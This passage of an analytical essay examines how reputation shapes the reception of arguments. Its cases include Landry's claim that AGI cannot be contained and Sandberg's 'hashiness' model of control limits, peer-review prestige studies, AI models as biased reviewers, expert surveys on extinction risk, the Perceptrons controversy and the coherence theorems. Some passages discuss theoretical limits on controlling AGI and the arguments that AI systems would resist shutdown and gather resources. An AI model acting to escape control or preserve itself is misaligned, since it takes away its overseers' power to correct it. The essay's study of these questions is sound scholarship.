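Ellen accused Christiano of a double standard. Christiano had once written that it "feels" as if it should be possible to avoid the worst kinds of misalignment, and other researchers had accepted this without asking for a proof. Landry had spent 15 years and written hundreds of pages on the question, but readers dismissed him for claiming the opposite. Another commenter agreed that Christiano was being unusually strict.

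The two statements needed different support, because Christiano had presented his as a hunch and Landry had claimed certainty. The complaint is more convincing when applied to funding. Ellen pointed out that Open Philanthropy had bet tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists, and proposed spending a few million to find out whether one does. That proposal would make sense even if Landry's argument were wrong.

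Ellen's second answer was that Kurt Gödel would have failed the same test. If he had posted an outline of his incompleteness theorem on a forum, with its strange method and sweeping conclusion, a leading mathematician might have called him a crank. In fact, Gödel announced his result at a conference in 1930, and John von Neumann, who was there, worked out a further consequence within weeks. Gödel published a complete proof in 1931, which was difficult, but other logicians could check each step without first accepting a new philosophy. The example shows that a surprising claim of impossibility can be true, but it does not help an author who has not yet published the steps.

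Landry's response, which Ellen posted, made matters worse. He said he had chosen the "100%" wording deliberately, to expose readers who cared more about social signaling than about reasoning. But the wording was also likely to put off the people he needed, busy experts who cared about reasoning. He then accused Christiano of rejecting the conservation laws of physics and of being the real crank. Christiano had said that the case against perpetual motion was very strong, and he later added that claiming complete certainty about it would be a forgivable exaggeration.

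In the same response, Landry wrongly claimed that every permitted step in a proof has a permitted inverse, so that if $X$ leads to $Z$, then $Z$ also leads back to $X$. For example, $x = 2$ implies $x^2 = 4$, but if $x^2 = 4$, $x$ could also be $-2$. The argument about AGI does not depend on this claim, so the mistake does not refute it, but it does give readers a reason to want every step of Landry's reasoning written out.

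Ellen's third answer was that the reasoning cannot be short. Even patient readers needed long conversations to follow each of Ellen's seven summaries, so Ellen advised newcomers to take months. When a commenter asked for a simple, fully specified argument, Ellen replied that a simple model would not be fully specified and that a fully specified one would overwhelm people. Other impossibility arguments have been both simple and fully specified. The HaltHarm program of Alfonseca and colleagues has two lines, so CSER could identify the assumption it rejected.

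### Sandberg's name

Before bringing up semiconductor factories, the same critic had called Landry a crank. Ellen replied by asking why, if that were true, Anders Sandberg was working with him. Sandberg was a researcher known at Oxford for quickly getting to the bottom of almost any academic subject. Ellen also mentioned elsewhere that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $170,000 for Landry's formal work. These were social cues in the work's favor, though Ellen had earlier objected when Christiano judged it by such cues.

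In the next comment, the critic reported reading more of Landry's work than Christiano had. The critic had scanned a 134-page version of Landry's 517-page book of metaphysics but could not make sense of it, and had read about 50 pages of his articles. The critic found the articles reasonably coherent but oddly worded and extremely overconfident.

Sandberg's involvement is some evidence that the work contained a question worth studying, but not that he accepted the answer. The critic, who made the same distinction, expected any paper by Landry and Sandberg to be respectable and to prove something like Rice's theorem or the 1970 theorem about controllers that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite. The critic thought such a result would be only slightly relevant to AI, because its premises would be too strong to describe real systems.

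Ellen accepted that the word "proof" put readers off, and said the two of them had already switched to "formal reasoning" for that reason. Ellen also gave the long reply about factories and human workers, and Landry wrote further answers. The critic did not respond, and Ellen remarked that the silence had begun just as the discussion reached the actual argument. The complaint is fair, because although critics had shown that the claims of proof and total certainty were unjustified, nobody in these exchanges tested in detail whether machines would remain safe once they stopped needing people. That question is clear enough to discuss without Landry's metaphysics.

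### The attempt to write it as mathematics

Ellen and Landry then tried to put the argument in a form others could check. The project plan, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, acknowledges that nobody had yet proved uncontainability in mathematical notation from empirically sound premises. Landry had written his reasoning in computer programs and his own analytical language, which other researchers could not readily use. Conveying a simplified model to Sandberg had taken eight hours of conversation. The plan asks volunteers not to look for flaws until they understand the model, and to trust that it is worth their time.

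Sandberg's description of the model is much clearer than Landry's essays. He proposes representing both the AGI and the system controlling it as functions that turn one string of bits into another. Each function has a complexity, measured by the size of the circuit needed to compute it, and a "hashiness", or how thoroughly it mixes up its input. In a very hashy function, changing one input bit changes the output unpredictably. Sandberg wanted to find out when a controller could still make such a function produce a desired output.

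Control might become impractical, as an extreme case shows. Suppose that the controller can choose only the AGI's input, that every output bit behaves like a coin flip, and that safety requires $k$ of those bits to have particular values. The controller will need about $2^k$ tries on average, or about 1,000 for 10 bits and $10^{30}$ for 100 bits. A more detailed safety requirement can therefore quickly become unattainable.

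But engineers avoid building systems that behave like this, and control is easier when the controller can block outputs than when it can only choose inputs. The filter described by Melo and colleagues would work on a hashy function too, if it could recognize a bad output and had a safe fallback. Ellen worries that harm appears only after an output has spread through the environment, so no filter could recognize it in advance. Applying the model to real machinery would require measuring how hashy the machinery and its surroundings are.

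The project ran from January to April 2025 at AI Safety Camp, a program for new research teams. Ellen led it, Sandberg directed the research and Landry supervised. The plan was to produce at least one draft paper by April and leave the extinction half of the argument for later. The team's entry in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* describes "a first, exploratory step" and reports no theorem. In it, the team asks whether the resources needed for control grow in proportion to a system's complexity, grow exponentially or jump at some point. Landry's argument depends on the answer, and Ellen had been writing as if it were known.

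In June 2025 the collaborators met at a workshop at the University of Louisville, where Yampolskiy works. The program in *Limits to Control Workshop* includes a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" By November 2026 the organizers had not filled in that page's results section. The reading list in HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop*, the host organization's page for the event, includes a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg and two members of the camp team, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. Landry is not listed as an author, and the three do not appear to have published the paper by December 2026. *Limits to Control*, a forum page that Ellen last edited in July 2025, still lists impossibility theorems among what the field hopes to discover.

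The critic's forecast therefore remains untested. Gumbau's work on self-modifying systems gives some idea of what success might look like. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* leaves it as "an empirical question" whether any particular system will go wrong. A similar theorem from Sandberg's team would support Landry's premise that control is incomplete. To show that extinction follows, Landry and Ellen would still need evidence about how fast real machinery drifts and how fast it can correct itself.

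## How an author's standing affects the verdict

Christiano gave Landry's essay only a light reading because his time was limited, as it is for every expert who receives unsolicited arguments. Alharbi (2026) reports in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* that ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, received 19,814 submissions and needed about 80,000 reviews. A conference at least promises that somebody will look at each paper, but nobody has to read an essay posted online. People use quick signs to decide whether to start reading one, and the quickest to check is who wrote it.

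### What a filter saves and what it loses

Suppose that one in a thousand claimed proofs of famous results is right. Suppose also that some warning sign appears in 80% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones, so it is twenty times as common in the wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a paper with the sign is right are

$$\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{0.04}{0.80}=\frac{1}{19{,}980}.$$

For a million claimed proofs, the numbers come out like this:

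| | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| With the sign | 40 | 799,200 | 1 in 19,981 |
| Without the sign | 960 | 199,800 | 1 in 209 |

A reader who skips every paper with the sign avoids 80% of the work and finds correct proofs nearly five times as fast. More than 99% of the remaining papers are still wrong, so passing the filter justifies reading a paper but not believing it. A second sign of the same strength would help as much again only if it were unrelated to the first. The signs are usually related, because an author who has never worked with other mathematicians tends to show several at once.

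The filter also discards 40 correct proofs. Any one reader would be foolish to look for them, since finding one would mean reading about 20,000 rejected papers. But if every reader uses the same sign, nobody reads those 40. If three readers used three unrelated signs of equal quality, all three would reject only about one correct proof in 16,000. An author's name, even if it is a reliable sign, doesn't give readers this protection, because they all see the same name and an author unknown to one reader is usually unknown to the next.

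### Aaronson's ten signs

Around the start of 2008, a mathematician posted a claimed fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson declined to read the paper. László Babai, an authority on the problem, set everything else aside to study it, and the mathematician soon withdrew the claim. The claim got checked because the two experts had different standards for deciding what to read.

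In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson explained how he decides in ten minutes whether such a paper is worth reading. He admitted that the author's identity plays some role, but he saw the danger of elitism and limited his list to what a reader can tell from the text.

Some of Aaronson's signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong test the argument itself: the method would also prove something stronger that is probably false, it contradicts a known impossibility result, or the author announces a proof in the abstract but writes in the conclusion only that the method "seems to work". Other signs mainly reflect the author's training. They include not using TeX (the standard software for typesetting mathematics), citing no earlier work, spending pages on textbook definitions and dwelling on the philosophical implications. An editor could fix all of these without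 changing a step of the proof. Aaronson thought the TeX test alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though he knew of two researchers with real breakthroughs who didn't use TeX, and a commenter added a third.

These signs of training have lost most of their value since 2008, because anyone can now have an AI system produce tidy TeX with a full set of references. Readers now have to rely on the tests of substance, which take longer, and on the author's name.

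The sign that Aaronson found most often decisive, and hardest to apply, is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He compared it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes, then told you are in Beijing. One commenter objected that a famous and correct 2002 paper, which showed that computers can quickly test whether a number is prime, also showed this sign and two others. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in that paper. So two informed readers can disagree about whether the same text shows this sign. It is still fair to apply the sign to a two-line program that supposedly settles what engineers can ever build. It justifies suspicion of Alfonseca and colleagues' argument, but CSER still had to find the wrong assumption.

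### One paper under different names

Von Neumann's reputation may have protected his proof. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how much an author's name matters, using a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith is a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same university.

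A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. The main comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, so the name could not influence who agreed to take part. These reviewers then received the manuscript with Inoua's name, Smith's name or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
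|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

If a journal consulted two independent reviewers and continued only when neither recommended rejection, this paper would pass about 12% of the time under Inoua's name, 27% with no name and 60% under Smith's. Smith's name also made reviewers more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, which they could have judged from the manuscript alone.

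The study used a single paper in a single field, and the reviewers knew they were part of a study, though not what it was about. Nobody knows which verdict was correct. If the paper deserved rejection, the reviewers who saw Inoua's name judged it best.

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied all the submissions to a conference on web search. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. If a paper had an even chance with names hidden, showing them would raise that chance to 62% for a famous author and 68% for a top company. However, reviewers could say which papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names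 preferred papers from top institutions, so some of the effect may come from differences in which reviewers got which papers.

Other studies have found a much smaller effect. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) had 4,147 scientists rate abstracts labelled as coming from different countries and universities, and the labels made little difference to the ratings. This may be because a university's name impresses people less than a laureate's.

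Names seem to matter most in close cases. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, analyzed more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, where review is anonymous but many authors post their papers online beforehand. Papers from more prestigious institutions got higher ratings even when reviewers couldn't look up who wrote them, but the gap was larger when reviewers could. The difference in the gap between the least and most prestigious institutions was at most about 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, and it was concentrated near the line between acceptance and rejection. Zhao and colleagues call this an upper bound, because authors who post early tend to come from stronger institutions. It could also understate the effect of seeing a name, since nobody knows how many reviewers looked.

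Anonymity may not fully remove the advantage. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) reports that under anonymous review, the acceptance rate for borderline papers was 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points lower for those without an author from a top-25 institution than for those with one. The gap came from the final decisions, not the reviewers' scores. The people making those decisions may have favored prestige, or they may have noticed strengths that the scores didn't reflect.

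### AI systems as reviewers

Zhao and colleagues also had five AI models rate 600 of the papers, changing only a one-line description of the author. All but GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points more when the author was a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations than when the author was little known. In a similar test, *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that crediting a paper to a "world-leading lab" raised its score by 0.25 points on average, while crediting it to a "lesser-known institution" lowered it by 0.72.

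Alharbi found no such effect in two older open-weight models, but those models hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones, so an author's fame was unlikely to change their scores much. They gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1, including ones that human reviewers had scored at 3.4, and they missed 88% of the errors that Alharbi had planted in the manuscripts.

A small average effect can also hide larger biases on individual texts. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models score four of his own texts and changed only the name in the filename. The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points out of ten, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one text 0.56 points lower when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival model, and another 0.75 points higher.

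Hiding the author from the model is an obvious remedy. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Prestige over merit*, after finding that GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, rated papers from less prestigious universities slightly lower. They argue that people often guess who wrote an anonymous paper, whereas a model has only the text it receives. However, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the study's ten papers until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts.

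Howell and colleagues call the effect bias because the text was identical, so the affiliation carried no information about its quality. But a reviewer who sees only one version doesn't know that, and one who can't check every step may reasonably expect better work from an author with a good record. That expectation becomes bias when the reviewer gives the name more weight than the record justifies, or lets it affect their judgment of something easy to check. These experiments measure how much weight reviewers give to names, but not how much names deserve, which depends on how often people with high standing turn out to be right.

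### The extinction warnings of 2023

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, along with hundreds of other researchers and public figures. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but gives no argument. An introduction explains that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement aims to overcome this.

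The main arguments were already old. Steve Omohundro had argued for instrumental convergence in 2008, saying that AI systems with very different goals would protect themselves and gather resources, and Nick Bostrom had set out a full case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The main change was in the evidence about timing. Hinton said in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. This raises the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, that such systems will be possible soon, but it is little evidence about whether they will be hard to align. Hinton also stressed that copies of a digital system can share what each has learned, but that too is mainly a reason to expect AI to be powerful rather than hostile.

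The signatures answered the objection that only people who didn't understand neural networks took the danger seriously. They were weaker evidence that the danger was real, because hundreds of signers who have read the same books and listened to each other have not checked the arguments independently. Experts of equal standing also disagreed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and puts the chance near zero.

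People still cite eminence as if it showed how accurate someone's forecasts are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions the "luminaries" who signed, and introduces Bengio as the most cited living scientist before giving his estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe. Citations measure how much Bengio has influenced science, not how well he forecasts. Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. For decades he correctly maintained that neural networks would work, while most of his colleagues doubted it. But in 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals went on training them.

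Some newer warnings come from people inside AI companies. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at over 10%, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. A day later, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field had backed the warning. Researchers at such companies may have seen unreleased systems, so they could have evidence that the 2023 signers lacked. Outsiders cannot check that evidence unless the researchers publish it.

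### What AI researchers know about the arguments

Surveys also include researchers who are not famous. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited, but he declined because he thought many of the questions took a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other skeptics did the same, the results overstate how worried the field was. Researchers are still concerned. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes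 a new survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

An expert's opinion of an argument is worth more if the expert knows the argument. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Much of the case for extinction risk depends on instrumental convergence, but 63% of the respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem itself.

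People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technology, and their views barely changed.

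Many of those who accept the warnings don't know the argument either. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% must have been in both groups. Some of them may know the idea without its name, because 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The sample is small and only a tenth of those invited replied, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole field. Still, a count of expert opinions on AI risk probably includes many people on both sides who have never examined the main argument.

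### Does standing predict accuracy?

The most direct way to judge how much weight an expert deserves is to compare their past forecasts with what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for 284 political experts over about twenty years. He reported in 2005 that those most in demand with the media were, if anything, less accurate than the rest.

For AI, the best evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters failed to change each other's minds. The 80 specialists had earned their standing through research, and the 89 superforecasters had earned theirs through earlier forecasts. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

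In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the questions whose answers were known by then. Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

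The specialists had therefore given nearly four times as much probability to what happened as the other group had. Based on that question alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favor the specialists by almost four to one. Further questions about AI progress add less evidence than they seem to, because a single misjudgment of the general pace would explain most of the misses.

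An author who has been right about the pace of AI can still be wrong about the danger. Forecasters can't build a track record on extinction, because nobody would survive to check the prediction, but they can build one on related questions that will be settled sooner, such as whether next year's models will resist being shut down in tests.

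## Sound objections that went unheard for years

Mistaken arguments can last partly because people defer to famous authors, but two cases in AI also had other causes. In one, many researchers took a correct book about simple neural networks as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. In the other, writers on AI risk cited a group of theorems for about fifteen years in support of a claim that none of them proves.

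### Exclusive-or and the single threshold unit

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, early neural networks that learned to classify images. A perceptron's output comes from a threshold unit, which multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights, and Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights solves a task, his training rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

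For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest is exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that a single unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$ could compute it. The weights would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | $0 \le \theta$ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | $w_1 > \theta$ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | $w_2 > \theta$ |
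| 1, 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no single unit can compute XOR.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) illustrates how one extra unit solves the problem. This hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input directly with weight 1 and the hidden unit's signal with weight −2.

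| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Specialists knew this years before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to explain the limits of single-layer networks and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. But he wrote that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

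### What "Perceptrons" proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analyzed a more capable machine than the single unit above. Their perceptron has a layer of fixed detectors between the image and the output unit. Each detector computes some simple function of the image, and training changes only the weights between the detectors and the output. If detectors could compute any function of the image, a single one could do the whole task and there would be nothing to prove. Minsky and Papert therefore limited either the number of image points that each detector depends on, which they called the perceptron's order, or the diameter of the area it covers.

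XOR is easy for this machine. A detector connected to both points can compute the product $x_1x_2$, and the output unit then only has to check whether

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2 > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A perceptron of order 2 can compute XOR. *The Perceptron* (2026), an article in the Indian Institute of Science magazine IISc Connect, therefore overstates the limits of Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron when it says that the machine could never solve XOR. The Mark I had 512 detectors, each connected to up to 40 of its 400 image points. A machine of that design could compute XOR for two points if the right detectors happened to be connected to them.

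The theorems are about what happens as images get larger. One concerns parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd or even. For two points, parity is XOR. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity for $n$ points only if at least one detector depends on all $n$.

Suppose a perceptron of order $k$ computes parity. Parity depends only on how many points are active, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the points gives a perceptron that still works. Its total now depends only on the number of active points, $m$, and is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$. As $m$ goes from 0 to $n$, the total number of points, parity changes $n$ times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold $n$ times. It can cross at most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least $n$.

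Another theorem concerns connectedness, whether all parts of a figure join up. One example figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical line joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both lines join the middle bar to the top one, the bottom bar is separate. Moving only one line down connects all three bars, but moving both leaves the top bar separate.

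Now suppose that no detector is wide enough to cover both ends. Let $S$ be the perceptron's total for the original figure, and let $a$ and $b$ be the changes caused by moving the left and right lines. To classify all four figures correctly, the perceptron would need

$$S \le \theta,\quad S+a>\theta,\quad S+b>\theta,\quad S+a+b\le\theta.$$

These are the XOR conditions with $S$ in place of 0. The first two imply that $a$ is positive, so adding $a$ to the third total cannot lower it to the threshold. Perceptrons of low order also cannot recognize connectedness. To do so on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron would need some detectors that each depend on many hundreds of points.

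The book also shows that perceptrons can do some things, such as recognize convex figures. Detectors that each depend on only three points are enough for this, because a figure is convex unless some point outside it lies on a straight line between two points inside it. Papert (1988) wrote in *One AI or Many?* that more than half of the book consisted of findings in the perceptron's favor.

### What it guessed, and what readers took from it

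None of these theorems covers a network with several trainable layers. For those networks, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. They acknowledged that someone might still find a powerful theorem about how such networks learn.

According to Papert, people took *Perceptrons*, his book with Marvin Minsky, as proof that the whole neural-network approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He blamed a habit in AI of judging mechanisms as good or bad in general instead of asking which tasks they suit. He also admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and said that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing money and effort go to practical applications he considered misguided. The book's introduction had called most earlier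 writing on perceptrons "without scientific value", which did not encourage people to read its results narrowly. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". He thought that he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do.

### Who could have answered

David Block, a mathematician at Cornell University who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed the book in 1970 and identified the gap. He wrote that the simple perceptron had been only "a temporary handhold" for Rosenblatt's group, but Minsky and Papert treated it as final. The abilities of perceptrons with more layers and with feedback were still mostly unexplored. Block added that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human vision doesn't need to either. His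 point about scope was correct, though his point about vision doesn't help an engineer who needs a machine to detect whether a number is odd or even.

But Block could not produce a trained multilayer network, so he was asking readers to wait for results. Grete Hermann had been in a similar position when she criticized von Neumann's proof without a working hidden-variable theory.

Others who understood the gap had stopped working on the problem. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had studied networks with two trainable layers in the early 1960s. Widrow told Olazaran that the book's negative results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had studied. But the group could train the first layer only when it kept the second one fixed. They "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", he said. He moved to adaptive antennas and signal processing, where the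 same learning rule worked well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. It turned to robotics based on symbolic AI, the rival approach Minsky favored, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules.

Rosenblatt continued his research with Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but he had little money and few allies. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his forty-third birthday.

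The answer came in the 1980s with back-propagation, a method for working out how much each weight in a multilayer network contributed to an error. Papert describes an experiment in which a small network learned XOR after 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle, and he was not very impressed. But developers now use back-propagation to train language models on an enormously larger scale, and Minsky and Papert were plainly wrong to judge multilayer networks sterile. They were closer to the truth about theory. Back-propagation works very well, but it has no general guarantee of finding the right weights, of the kind Rosenblatt's rule had for single-layer networks.

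### Did the book cause the decline?

Olazaran found that neural-network research was already in serious trouble by 1965 or 1966, at least three years before the book was published. These dates are a problem for the popular story, repeated by IISc Connect, that the book's criticism "triggered the first AI winter", a long slump in AI research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book came out. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000 or $50,000. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer millions, but it wanted applications, and Rosenblatt wasn't promising any. Growth in overall American science funding also slowed from about 1965.

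In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh argues that AI did not slump in the 1970s. A later column in the same magazine dates the real AI winter to the collapse of a boom in expert systems that had begun in the 1980s. Membership of the main American computing society's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. This growth is good evidence against a general AI winter in the 1970s, but it doesn't show what happened to neural networks, because symbolic AI could have grown while work on neural networks shrank.

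The dates don't completely clear Minsky and Papert, because their arguments may have done some of their damage before the book was published. Minsky had criticized perceptrons in print in 1961, and Olazaran says that many of the book's arguments were well known by the mid-1960s and had already affected the field. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later recalled the "dampening effects" of their hostility.

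Olazaran attributes the outcome mainly to power. Minsky and Papert's side had ARPA's money, access to digital computers and a fast-growing research program, while Rosenblatt's side could not recruit comparable allies. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official version of the debate, in which researchers had to abandon neural networks, was a product of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy. He has good evidence that the book's theorems did not justify abandoning the field. But his method assumes that technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and cannot cause that ending, so it could never have shown that the technical problems were decisive. His own interviews suggest that these problems mattered a great deal. Widrow said he left because he could not train the networks, and a larger grant might not have changed that.

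### The coherence theorems

The other case began in 2007, when Steve Omohundro tried to show that any AI system without certain vulnerabilities must behave as if it chose actions to maximize expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes to the system, weighted by their probabilities.

Writers on AI safety turned this into an argument with three steps:

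1. There are "coherence theorems", which state that an agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximizer is liable to make dominated choices. A choice is dominated if another available one is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not make dominated choices.
3. So they will act like expected-utility maximizers.

From there, writers often go on to argue that such systems will pursue goals single-mindedly, gather resources and resist being switched off.

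Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, looked up the theorems and reported in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them states what the first step requires.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms | Nothing about dominated choices |
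| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other sets of axioms | Nothing about dominated choices |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss | Limits beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Limits beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | Assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

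Preferences are transitive if an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. Completeness can fail even if the agent always chooses something when it has to, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent.

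Thornley illustrates the difference with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't decide between the egg and the album will probably still be undecided if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one is not maximizing any utility function. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, so the egg with a dollar must have higher utility. But it has no preference between the album and either of these, so the album's utility would have to equal both, which is impossible.

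### An agent that can't be exploited

Critics of incomplete preferences say that a trader could exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the agent has an egg and a dollar. The trader offers an album for both, and the agent has no objection, so it trades. The trader then offers the egg back, without the dollar, for the album. The agent again has no objection, so it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

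| First offer | Second offer | The agent ends up with | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | None | Egg and dollar | No |
| Accepts the album | Refuses | Album | No |
| Accepts the album | Accepts the egg alone | Egg | Yes |

The agent doesn't have to end up in the last row. Under a rule Thornley proposes, it never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it will refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. It still prefers neither the album nor the egg to the other, so its preferences stay incomplete, but the trader can't get its dollar for nothing.

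The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its own preferences. Suppose the agent gave up A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, which leaves only C, but the agent likes C even less than B. Then C is also worse than A, so an agent that knew the later offers would never have given up A. The rule therefore never causes this problem for an agent that has transitive strict preferences and can foresee the offers and reason backward from them.

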